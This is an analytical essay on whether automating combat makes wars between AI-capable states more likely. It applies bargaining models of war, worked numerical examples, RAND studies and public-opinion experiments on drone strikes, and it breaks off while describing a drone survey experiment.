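# Does automating combat make wars between AI-capable states more likely?

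## The question and the bargaining model of war

Automated combat is fighting in which machines do work that soldiers once did. It includes armed aircraft that crews control from another continent, missile batteries that fire on incoming rockets faster than a person could give the order, and munitions that search an area and attack whatever matches a stored description. Armed forces have had some of these weapons for decades. In the 2020s the machines became cheap and numerous, and software took over more of the work.

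On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would gather the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Officials in charge of the project want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They say its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which Hegseth describes as beating expensive weapons with cheap ones.

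Many people fear that states with automated forces will go to war more readily. Leaders hold back because they have to answer for the soldiers who die. If machines replace soldiers in combat, that restraint weakens, and leaders fight over things they would once have let pass. The fear is strongest for AI-capable states, meaning states able to build or buy AI-enabled weapons and field them in large numbers, because two of them could in principle fight each other for a long time with few soldiers in danger on either side.

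This reasoning covers only one leader's decision. The other side can often see that its opponent has become more willing to fight, and it may respond by giving way, arming, or offering a deal. The effect of automation on war therefore depends on how the two states interact, which is the subject of the bargaining model of war.

### What counts as automated combat

Automated weapons differ mainly in who picks the target. With a remotely piloted aircraft, or drone, a remote operator does, though that person may have less control than the name suggests. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final targets on their screens. But each quadcopter also carried software that could correct its flight path after the radio signal dropped and detonate it on impact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions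 Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

Automatic defensive weapons shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft under rules that a crew sets in advance, because the threat arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The American Patriot air-defence system can work this way. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, did not cover Patriot, according to *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013).

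An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. This follows the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes. The definition also covers weapons whose attacks a supervisor can stop but does not have to approve. Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s. A more recent candidate is the V2U, a Russian munition that loiters over an area before it dives. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence later called it autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets without an operator.

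The hardware often does not settle whether a weapon is autonomous. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that could carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. If that procedure changed, the same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon. US law and policy leave room for such a change. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a human "in the loop", although Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which nobody has formally defined. The definitions are also changing, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from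 the Washington think tank CSIS.

AI is also used further back from the fighting. Software sifts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts courses of action for commanders. Just Security reports that in the war in Iran, such software was automating or advising on steps that come before and after a weapon fires. CSIS would count the whole chain of software as a weapon in its own right, but it seems better to separate advisory software from automated combat when asking whether war becomes more likely. Software that advises commanders does not take soldiers out of danger, so if it affects the odds of war, it does so through the speed and quality of decisions.

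Replacing a drone's remote operator with an autonomous system saves few further lives, because the drone has already taken the pilot out of the cockpit. Autonomy adds scale, because one person can launch many machines, and resistance to jamming, because the machines need no radio link. So the argument that leaders fight more when their own soldiers are safe already applies in full to drones, and states have used armed drones for long enough to leave a record.

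### Strikes, escalation and war

People who say that automation will "cause more wars" may mean any of three outcomes. Initiation is the first use of force, such as a single strike on a radar station after which both sides stop. Escalation is the widening or intensifying of an existing conflict. War is sustained fighting between the armed forces of two states. Automation could make some of these more likely and others less likely. Drones might make small strikes more common without making wars more common, and a low-risk strike might even let a leader look tough and avoid a larger conflict. Evidence that drones encourage strikes is therefore weak evidence that they make war more likely.

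Researchers most often use a minimum number of deaths to decide which conflicts count as wars. The Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer and Melvin Small founded, has lists of wars going back to 1816. Its *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) requires sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths of combatants within twelve months. That threshold is a convention, and *A deeper look at interstate war data* (Reiter, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) applies the project's rules but also lists conflicts with as few as 500 battle deaths.

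Suppose two states send 20,000 uncrewed aircraft and boats at each other over a strait for two weeks. Nearly all the machines are lost at sea, a dozen technicians die, and the loser gives up its claim to the strait. The Correlates of War (COW) rule was not designed for such a battle, and by its count of deaths this would fall far short of a war. The project's founders would probably accept that result. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* quotes them calling the taking of human life war's "primary and dominant characteristic".

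Defining war by its death toll makes sense for someone who wants to know how much suffering to expect, but the question here is how readily states fight. The two states in the strait failed to settle a dispute, used force on a large scale, and both suffered losses. It makes more sense to call this a war and record its death toll separately. Otherwise automation could reduce the number of recorded wars simply by lowering the deaths per battle, even if states resorted to force as often as before.

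The rule also works poorly for lopsided fighting. A state counts as a participant in a war if it loses at least 100 people or has at least 1,000 armed personnel in active combat. If one side's machines kill 3,000 enemy soldiers while it loses nobody, and 600 operators run the campaign from consoles at home, that state meets neither threshold. On a strict reading, there was no war between two states. Even with 2,000 operators, a coder would have to decide whether a person at a console 500 kilometres away is in active combat, and the 1982 wording is unclear on this. Battle deaths also exclude civilians, so a machine campaign against power stations and cities could kill thousands of them without raising the count.

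### The bargaining range

Wars are costly and leaders know this beforehand, yet wars recur. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory on this puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He argued that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two states from reaching the same outcome without fighting. If a war ends with a province changing hands and 50,000 dead on each side, both states would have been better off if the province had changed hands without the deaths. Fearon thought the usual explanation, that a state fights when it expects to gain more than the war will cost, did not account for their failure to settle.

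Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, hold that this way of thinking has now displaced the older one in the field's widely used textbooks. (The textbook they cite is one that Lake co-wrote, though few specialists would dispute the claim.)

In the bargaining model of war, two states, A and B, disagree over something worth 1, such as a strip of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins, and both costs are above zero.

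A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A. B's is 1 − p − c_B. So A prefers the settlement when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This bargaining range has a width of c_A + c_B, so it always exists because both costs are above zero.

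Suppose state A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war against state B, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A can then expect 0.5 from war and B 0.3, which add up to only 0.8 because of the 0.2 lost in fighting. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would.

| A's share in the settlement | A's gain compared with war | B's gain compared with war | Who would rather fight |
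|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.25 | A |
| 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.15 | nobody |
| 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.05 | nobody |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.05 | B |

If A grows stronger, so that p rises to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays the same width. Lake and Wan conclude that power determines who gets more in a settlement but doesn't affect the probability of war. Contrary to a common worry about military AI, the model therefore predicts that if better machines make a state stronger, and everyone knows by how much, that state will get better terms and war will be no more likely.

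Most people expect automation to act on the costs of war. In the model, c_A is A's cost of war as a share of what A stands to win. A war that costs a state the equivalent of 10 billion dollars has a cost of 0.1 if the prize is worth 100 billion to it, and of 0.8 if the prize is worth 12.5 billion. A state that cares a great deal about an issue therefore has a low cost of war, which is how the model accounts for resolve, the willingness to suffer over an issue. The cost includes money, wrecked ports, lost trade and lost political support as well as soldiers' lives, and automation may leave some of these other losses unchanged or make them worse. If the total does fall, the bargaining range narrows, so it matters how a narrower range affects the chance of war.

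Fearon's argument needs few assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. And the prize must be divisible. A stake that nobody can split, such as a throne, could in principle cause a war, but Fearon thinks that side payments and links to other issues nearly always create something to divide. When they don't, he thinks the reason is usually domestic politics.

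### Why states miss the deal

Under these assumptions a deal always exists, so war occurs only if something prevents the two states from finding or keeping it. Fearon finds two such obstacles plausible.

The information problem arises when each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. The same problem occurs in lawsuits. When a patient sues a hospital, both would pay heavy legal fees at trial, so there is some settlement they would both prefer. But the hospital's lawyers know how bad the internal records look, the patient knows how bad the injury is, and each side does better by sounding confident. As a result, some cases go to trial that both parties would have paid to avoid. Courts can at least order the two sides to disclose documents, but nobody can order a state to do so.

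A variation on the earlier numbers shows how a rational state can end up at war this way. A's cost is still 0.1 and p is still 0.6, but A now thinks there is a 70 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 30 percent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If A demands a share just under 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands just under 0.9, B accepts if its cost is high, because fighting would yield only 0.1, but fights if its cost is low. On average the bigger demand brings A about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78, which is more than the 0.7 from the smaller one. So A makes the bigger demand and knowingly accepts a 30 percent chance of war.

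A learns nothing if B simply says that its costs are low, because a B with high costs would say the same to get a better offer. A can learn about B's costs only from an act that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take, and such acts can themselves raise the risk of war.

States can disagree about strength as well as resolve. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 1. When that total exceeds 1 by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no settlement can satisfy both. Japan could not resolve the disagreement by explaining its estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and revealing the plan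 of attack would have spoiled it.

The commitment problem is different, because it can arise even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither could rely on the agreement. The prospect of meeting again does not help, because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate.

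No authority enforces agreements between states, but Fearon argues that this matters only in particular circumstances. It matters, for instance, when attacking first greatly improves the odds of winning, when one side expects to be much stronger later and cannot credibly promise to keep honouring today's terms, or when the disputed thing is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the improved position to press for more. A costly war followed that, on Fearon's reading, both governments wanted to avoid.

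Fearon concedes that secrets and the lack of a world government are permanent, so neither can explain why two states fight in one decade and not in another. In his framework, the explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the costs of war, the speed at which power shifts and the advantage of striking first. Automation could plausibly alter all of these, as well as how much of a state's strength its rivals can see. The model is useful here because anyone who claims that automation causes war has to identify which quantity it changes and show that the change makes deals harder to reach or to keep.

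### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is that it treats a state as a single person who both wins the prize and bears the losses. Real leaders may gain the glory while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. Fearon calls explanations based on this split very important in practice but deliberately sets them aside. Yet the popular fear that leaders will fight more once no soldiers come home dead is at least half about this split. Automation may reduce a country's total losses from war, or it may reduce only the losses to the leader who orders it, while the country loses as much as before. Telling these apart requires studying voters and politicians, which the basic model leaves out.

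The bargaining model also does not account for errors in judgment. Fully rational states with the same facts should arrive at the same estimate of who would win. Real military staffs often do not, especially when the weapons are new and nobody has seen them used at scale. Fearon suspected that such errors matter more than secrecy in disputes over relative strength. If leaders reasoned as the theory supposes, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them lower their estimate of their own chances, but he knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record where this happened.

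In the model, states choose between peace and a single all-or-nothing war, so it leaves out limited strikes and accidents. Just Security lists hacking, unforeseen interactions with the environment and attacks on the wrong target among the known weaknesses of autonomous weapons, and any of these could start a fight that neither state chose. Such an accident becomes a war only if leaders on both sides keep fighting when they could stop. At that point the same questions about costs, hidden information and broken promises apply, and leaders have less time to answer them.

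## What cheaper fighting does to the chance of war

According to the popular argument that automation leads to war, machines reduce the losses a state suffers when it fights, so leaders who choose war have less to lose, which makes war more likely. Dodwell (2026) gives a recent version in *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict*, connecting the world's decline on the Global Peace Index with AI that lets armies kill more people more quickly and cheaply.

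Recent drone wars provide evidence on the first premise, and research on voters provides evidence on the second. The third, that states fight more when war is cheaper, looks the safest because people buy more of most things when the price falls. War differs from most purchases, though, because the opponent can offer a settlement instead, and that offer depends partly on how cheap the war would be.

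### Costs that both sides know

In the earlier example, where A had a 0.6 chance of winning and fighting cost each side 0.1 of the stake, the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. If automation halves both costs, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65, and if it cuts them to 0.01, to between 0.59 and 0.61. Two states that know all these numbers can still settle, so cheaper fighting doesn't make war between them more likely.

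Cheaper fighting narrows the range of settlements that both states prefer to war, but this makes war more likely only if something can keep the states from settling. Disagreement about strength can do that. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.5. If war costs each side 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute, A insists on a share of at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.4, so they can still agree. If war costs each side only 0.04, A insists on at least 0.56 and B on at least 0.46. Those shares add up to 1.02, so no settlement satisfies both states, and they fight.

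The two states disagree as much in the second case as in the first, but their combined cost of war is now smaller than the disagreement. Only the combined cost matters here, so a given saving has the same effect whichever side automates. This supports the third premise.

### Costs that one side has to guess

States may agree about strength and still not know how much a war would hurt the other side. Suppose A makes a single demand, a share x of the stake, and B either accepts it or fights. A knows p and its own cost, but knows only that B's cost, c_B, is equally likely to take any value between a low value L and a high value H.

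B gets 1 − x if it accepts and expects 1 − p − c_B if it fights, so it accepts when c_B is at least x − p. This difference, d, is the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. The probability that c_B is above d, so that B accepts, is (H − d)/(H − L). The probability of war is (d − L)/(H − L).

A receives p + d if B accepts and expects p − c_A if B fights. On average, then, A can expect

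p − c_A + (d + c_A)(H − d)/(H − L).

The first part, p − c_A, is what A would get if war were certain. The rest is the chance of a settlement multiplied by d + c_A, which is what A gains by settling rather than fighting. A larger demand increases that gain but makes a settlement less likely.

A's best demand makes the product (d + c_A)(H − d) as large as possible. That product is zero when d = −c_A and again when d = H, and because it is a parabola it peaks halfway between them, at d = (H − c_A)/2. So A demands p + (H − c_A)/2. Putting this value of d into the formula for the chance of war gives

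(H − c_A − 2L) / (2(H − L)).

If the result is negative, A does best to demand p + L, which every possible B accepts, so the chance of war is zero.

With L = 0, H = 0.2, c_A = 0.1 and p = 0.6, A demands 0.65, faces a 25 percent chance of war and gets an average return of 0.6125. If A demanded 0.6, B would certainly accept and A would get 0.6. The riskier demand therefore gains A only about one hundredth of the stake on average, and a leader with even a slight dislike of war beyond the cost c_A would demand 0.6 instead. The table shows how the risk of war changes with the costs.

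| Situation | L | H | c_A | A's demand (p = 0.6) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Only A's cost halves | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 37.5% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Only B's highest possible cost falls | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.625 | about 17% |
| A more expensive war | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0% |
| The expensive war with 0.1 off every cost | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 25% |

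When only A's cost halves, A has less to lose from a refusal, so it asks for more and B refuses more often, as the popular argument predicts. When both sides' costs halve, A again has less to lose, but B is readier to refuse, and the two effects cancel exactly. With L = 0, the formula simplifies to 1/2 − c_A/(2H), so the risk depends only on the ratio of A's cost to B's highest possible cost. When only B's highest possible cost falls, A is less likely to face an opponent that would give up a lot to avoid war, so it asks for less and the risk drops.

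Automation can therefore raise or lower the chance of war, depending on whether the state that automates is making demands or resisting them. Dodwell's worry is about cheaper killing, which also raises the other side's losses. If A's cost falls to 0.05 while H rises to 0.3, the chance of war rises to about 42 percent. Even if fighting cost A nothing, the chance of war in this model could not exceed 50 percent, because B would still concede something to avoid a war and A would still want that concession.

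### Which costs the machines remove

The last two rows of the table show the effect of taking 0.1 off every cost, which raises the chance of war from zero to 25 percent. Halving every cost left it unchanged. The results differ because halving the costs also halves A's uncertainty about B, which is the gap between L and H. Taking a fixed amount off every cost leaves that gap at 0.2 but shrinks the losses that made A cautious.

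Whether the saving from automation is proportional depends on what A does not know. Suppose A knows that B would lose 20,000 soldiers in a war over an island, but not how much B values the island. Because costs are measured as shares of the stake, halving the number of dead soldiers halves B's cost whatever the island is worth to B. If both sides make this proportional saving, the risk of war stays the same.

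Suppose A has a good idea of how much soldiers' deaths would hurt B's government but can only guess how much a blockade would. Automating combat removes the harm A can estimate well and leaves the harm it has to guess at, so B's losses from war fall by a fixed amount. This can raise the risk of war even if only B, the resisting side, automates. With L = 0.05, H = 0.25 and c_A = 0.1, the chance of war is 12.5 percent. Lowering both L and H by 0.05 doubles it to 25 percent.

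In a third possible case, automation makes war less likely because it removes A's only uncertainty, which is how B's public would react to casualties. Suppose B's other costs are 0.05, casualties would add anything from 0 to 0.15, and A's cost is 0.05. The chance of war is then about 17 percent. If B replaces its soldiers with machines, A knows that B's cost is 0.05 and asks for exactly what B will concede, so there is no war.

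Real cases probably mix all of these, in proportions nobody has measured. The arithmetic suggests that cheaper fighting generally raises the risk of war when costs fall faster than the states' uncertainty about each other. New weapons untested in a large war probably make states less certain about each other's strength, which seems a better argument for the third premise than the comparison with prices.

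The calculations so far also assume that A makes a demand, but many people fear that leaders will start quarrels they would once have let pass. To model this, suppose that A already holds 0.6 of the stake and that making any demand would lose it 0.02 through sanctions and reduced goodwill. In the starting case, a demand brings A an average of 0.6125 − 0.02, or about 0.59, which is less than 0.6, so A leaves things as they are. If A's cost of war halves, that average rises to about 0.61, so A makes the demand. The chance of war goes from zero to 37.5 percent, a much bigger jump than the one in the table. Costs that fall gradually could produce no visible change for years and then make a whole class of disputes worth starting.

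### Grabs, fear and arms

In these examples one state makes demands and the other responds, but in the South China Sea or on a contested land border, either side can move first, perhaps by occupying ground and daring the other to force it out. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analyse such disputes and find that a higher cost of conflict can make conflict more likely.

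In the model, two states each hold part of a territory and decide whether to send forces across the dividing line to take a larger share. This move can't be reversed. Neither state knows how much the other would lose from sanctions or gain in public approval at home by moving. If only one state moves, the other can concede or fight. The challenger knows how much its rival would concede, so it claims exactly that much and gets it peacefully. Conflict occurs when both states move at once, because neither can back down.

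Suppose two equally strong states each hold half of a prize worth 1, and the first-strike advantage, the gain in the chance of winning from moving first, is 0.1. A defender that resists wins with probability 0.4. If conflict costs it 0.1, it expects 0.3 from fighting, so it will give up all but 0.3 of the prize. If conflict costs it 0.3, it will give up all but 0.1. The higher cost makes grabbing more rewarding, so both states are more likely to try it and collide. Once the cost reaches 0.4, the defender will give up everything. Any further increase makes a collision worse without making a successful grab more rewarding, so the risk falls.

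When the cost of conflict and the first-strike advantage add up to more than one half, reducing the cost raises the chance of conflict between equally matched states. When the sum is below one half, reducing the cost lowers that chance, contrary to the third premise. Baliga and Sjöström connect this result with the Cold War, when the enormous cost of a nuclear war did not stop the superpowers from challenging each other in Korea, Vietnam and Cuba. Their model predicts that if automation gradually reduced the cost of a war from a very high level, the risk would first rise and then fall.

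That prediction assumes each state knows how much the other will concede, so a lone challenge always succeeds without a fight. It leaves out A's uncertainty about B, which caused all the wars in the previous examples. Baliga and Sjöström accept that adding this uncertainty would make lone challenges riskier. Their result is best read as a second effect that works against the first when the costs of fighting are already low, and neither model shows which effect is larger.

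In the model, cheap conflict combined with a large first-strike advantage also makes states fear each other. A state that holds still while its rival moves loses land, and the model assumes that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount from the rival helps. So each state is more willing to move if it expects the other to. A few governments would move in any case. Governments that are nearly willing to move then do so out of fear of them, which frightens slightly more cautious governments, and so on. When conflict is expensive, by contrast, a state that expects its rival to move holds back, as in a game of chicken.

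Diplomatic reassurance helps when both sides act out of fear, but in a game of chicken, looking weak invites a challenge. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a strong missile defence could turn a game of chicken into a rivalry driven by fear, because it would make conflict much less damaging. Automated forces might do the same, in which case governments that still tried to avoid looking weak would make conflict more likely.

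A state that reduces only its own costs of fighting can make war more or less likely. If its costs are already low, a further cut makes it less willing to concede, so its rival has less to gain from aggression and becomes more cautious. If its costs are high, the cut makes it readier to act aggressively, and a rival that acts out of fear becomes readier to do the same.

*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) adds the decision to arm. In each period, two countries choose how much of their income to spend on weapons, see what the other has chosen, and then decide whether to attack. A war ends the game, and the winner takes part of the loser's future income. In the basic version, the countries can't make binding agreements, so they already face a commitment problem.

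The results agree with the popular view that cheaper fighting makes war more likely when the differences in cost are large. If war is expensive enough, the two countries can live in peace without arming at all. If war is very cheap, it can be certain even when they are evenly matched, because fighting once costs less than paying for a large army indefinitely. At costs in between, war is possible but not certain in any given period. In one example, next period's income counts half as much as this period's, a winner gains half the loser's future income, and the loser is left with nothing. Unarmed peace is then possible if war costs each country at least half of one period's income, and certain war is possible if it costs less than an eighth.

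Jackson and Morelli don't predict whether a small change in the cost of war makes war more or less likely, because cheaper war helps both lightly and heavily armed countries and the net effect depends on the starting point. They find that war becomes less frequent when heavy armament gets cheaper or gives a better chance of beating a weakly armed rival. More countries then choose a middling level of arms, which is enough to deter attack but too little to make attacking worthwhile. Cheap drones could plausibly reduce both the cost of arming and the cost of fighting. In this model those two changes can have opposite effects on the chance of war, so knowing that drones are cheap isn't enough to tell whether they make war more likely.

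### Whether a war of machines stays cheap

All these models assume that states know or can estimate the cost of war before they fight. Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that wars that begin with few deaths tend to become deadlier.

If two countries sent only machines to fight and one side's machines destroyed the other's, the loser would have lost equipment that it bought to avoid losing people. It could reject the winner's terms and build more machines, and it could still refuse if the winner bombed its factories. Gartzke thinks that to make a determined opponent give in, the winner eventually has to threaten something the opponent values more than hardware, which means people. If the two sides could truly agree in advance to accept the result of a battle between machines, they could also agree on the settlement it would lead to and skip the battle.

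The losing side has a similar motive. A state that sends machines instead of soldiers shows that it wants to avoid casualties, and perhaps that it doesn't care much about the dispute. Destroying its machines achieves little, but killing its citizens might make it withdraw. With no soldiers to attack on the battlefield, the weaker side turns to leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. Gartzke gives the example of the United States withdrawing from Somalia after the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 American soldiers.

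Gartzke's main historical example is the bombing of Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Britain and the United States built bomber fleets partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. Their crews could rarely hit military targets accurately, and the two governments came to accept, and then to intend, the bombing of cities, which killed very large numbers of civilians. Modern weapons are far more accurate, which weakens the parallel, but Gartzke's point is mainly about motive. He notes that the air campaign of 1991 wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces without driving his forces out of Kuwait. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) reaches a similar verdict on AI-aided air power in the war on Iran.

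*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites the American general Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s against the "cheap and easy way" of relying on aircraft and ships, which could leave a gap on the ground that only large numbers of infantry could fill. On this view, a government that starts a war with machines may later have to send soldiers to control territory.

Gartzke accepts that a contest between machines could settle a minor issue, because the loser may not care enough to go on. His argument is most convincing for disputes that matter a lot to at least one side. It also requires the losing side to have some way of attacking the other side's people. A poor country at war with a distant power often has none apart from terrorism, although long-range drones are becoming cheap enough to change this.

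If leaders foresee all this, they won't expect light losses from a war of machines, and the third premise hardly applies. If they don't, they may start wars expecting light losses and discover the real toll later. The danger then comes from their mistaken belief, and automation could save few lives or even lead to more deaths.

Gartzke expects fighting to become more frequent and less decisive. Rivals may use small amounts of force almost continuously, and some of these skirmishes may escalate. He also expects that when one side's machines are clearly superior, the weaker side will often concede without a fight, while the stronger side will start using force in places it once considered too unimportant to risk soldiers for. The number of conflicts might therefore change little even if automation had changed who fought whom. Battles between machines also reveal less about how much each side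 cares, which makes them harder to end.

### Aggression by major powers

One way a skirmish in a marginal place could lead to a war between great powers is through a confrontation over a third country. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, uses a game-theoretic model to study such a confrontation and applies it to autonomous weapons. In the model, better autonomous weapons may make war more likely in three ways: improving an attacker's prospects of success, lowering the economic cost of war, and increasing the political benefits of fighting.

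The first of these can make attacking the better choice if a state's odds improve while the terms stay fixed. This seems to conflict with the basic bargaining model, in which a state with better odds gets better terms, but governments can't easily rearrange a third country's territory and alliances each time the military balance shifts. The second is the third premise of the popular argument. The third doesn't depend on saving lives, since a leader might gain from a war even if it were as deadly and expensive as before.

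According to the RAND dissertation, none of the three effects is guaranteed, and each would give America's competitors only a marginal extra incentive to attack. It also includes a survey in which robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention. It recommends that the United States prioritise technology that improves the chance of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise over technology that makes the fighting itself cheaper, because a promise to defend a distant country is easier to believe if the defender can send forces at little cost. This fits the earlier calculation in which a fall in the resisting state's highest possible cost reduced the chance of war, although the dissertation specifically favours savings on mobilisation.

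Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, are more sceptical about large wars. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), they include lower costs of aggression among the six and accept that the barriers to aggression could appear lower if AI greatly reduces the human and material cost of war. They still think this is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because the forces that restrained leaders in the past remain. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management channels reduce the danger further.

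Nuclear deterrence is the most persuasive item on that list because it doesn't depend on soldiers' lives. If a war between two nuclear powers would cost each of them 0.9 of the stake, mostly through the risk of nuclear attack, and machines remove the 0.1 that comes from soldiers' deaths, the remaining 0.8 is still enormous. But nuclear deterrence does little for a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them. And in Baliga and Sjöström's model, even when the cost of conflict is very high, states can often try to seize something small and leave the other side to decide whether to start a war over it.

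The other restraints are less reliable. Automation may weaken human oversight. Leaders developed the habit of managing crises when using force usually put their own soldiers at risk, so their past behaviour is only a partial guide to what they will do when it doesn't. The RAND researchers' conclusion is about major wars, so it is compatible with Gartzke's expectation that small uses of force will multiply.

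## Whether the public supports wars that cost no soldiers

The basic bargaining model doesn't distinguish between the leader who orders a war and the soldiers who die in it. Soldiers' deaths restrain leaders mostly through voters, legislators and the press. Peter Singer, who writes on military technology, says that politicians who never have to send condolence letters stop treating war as a weighty decision.

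Singer is right only if the public is noticeably more willing to support a war when none of its own soldiers are at risk, and leaders act on that difference. Researchers have mostly studied public opinion, and their results support his fear less than one might expect.

### Deaths and the prospect of winning

Casualty sensitivity is how much public support for a war falls as the country's own soldiers die. The political scientist John Mueller developed the standard account of it in his work on American opinion during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both wars, support fell as casualties rose, steeply at first and then more slowly. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, suggest that people who were never strongly committed may stop supporting a war early, leaving a core of supporters who tolerate heavier losses.

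If the first few hundred deaths do much of the political damage, a war that is fought mainly by machines but kills a few hundred soldiers would still do much of that damage. Cutting deaths from 5,000 to 500 would reduce the damage by less than 90 percent. A government that sends drones first and infantry later would lose public support fastest when its soldiers began to die, after it had already committed itself to the war.

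James Burk's work undercuts the conclusion some scholars drew from the American withdrawal from Somalia, that the US public won't tolerate any casualties. He found that support for the Somalia mission had dropped before the battle that killed 18 Americans, and that Americans became more willing to fight after the bombing of the Marine barracks in Lebanon. Losses can also make people want to carry on so that the dead won't have died in vain, which Boettcher and Cobb think helped sustain support for the Iraq war. Losing drones presumably doesn't have that effect, so a war of machines might be easier to abandon as well as easier to start.

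Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler offer the main rival to Mueller's account. They accept that casualties reduce support, but argue that the public cares more about whether the war will succeed and whether it was right to fight it. On this view, people will tolerate deaths in a just war they expect to win, and machines help a leader mainly by making victory more likely. The two accounts differ most over a drone campaign that is making no progress but in which the country loses no soldiers. Mueller's curve suggests that such a campaign could continue without much protest, whereas Gelpi and his colleagues would expect it to lose support.

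Polls taken during real wars can't easily show how soldiers' deaths affect public support, because deaths and failure tend to occur together. The polls also leave out wars that governments avoided for fear of casualties. So researchers began writing fictional news reports about a planned attack, changing a detail between versions and giving each reader one at random. If one group supports the attack more than another, that detail should be the reason.

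### Experiments with drones and soldiers

In the summer of 2012 James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, recruited 1,248 Americans online and asked each to read about a planned strike on terrorist training camps in Yemen. In the basic version, drones would carry out the strike, which had a high chance of success and would kill no American soldiers or civilians. A second group read about a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties. A third group read that the drones were unlikely to succeed, and a fourth read that they would kill civilians. Everyone rated their support on a four-point scale.

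All three changes reduced support by a statistically significant amount. Civilian deaths reduced it most, followed by American casualties and then a poor chance of success. Walsh called the finding on civilian deaths a real surprise, and Wakeman (2012) highlighted it in *Public Opinion on the Use of Force*, a summary for the legal site Lawfare. But Walsh concluded that drones could make it much easier, and perhaps tempting, for presidents to use force abroad.

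The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The version with 25 casualties used a raid instead of drones, and people may dislike raids for reasons other than casualties. The ranking of the three effects also depends on wording, since "about 25" is a definite figure while "unlikely to succeed" leaves readers to imagine the failure. Walsh warned that his respondents weren't a random sample of Americans.

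Walsh's book with Marcus Schulzke uses better samples. In one experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults selected by the polling firm YouGov imagined being secretary of defense and chose between two planned attacks five times. The plans varied at random in six respects, including the weapon, the objective, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian casualties. Walsh and Schulzke left out military casualties because drone strikes would always have shown zero, and they worried that respondents would notice the pattern and base their choices on it.

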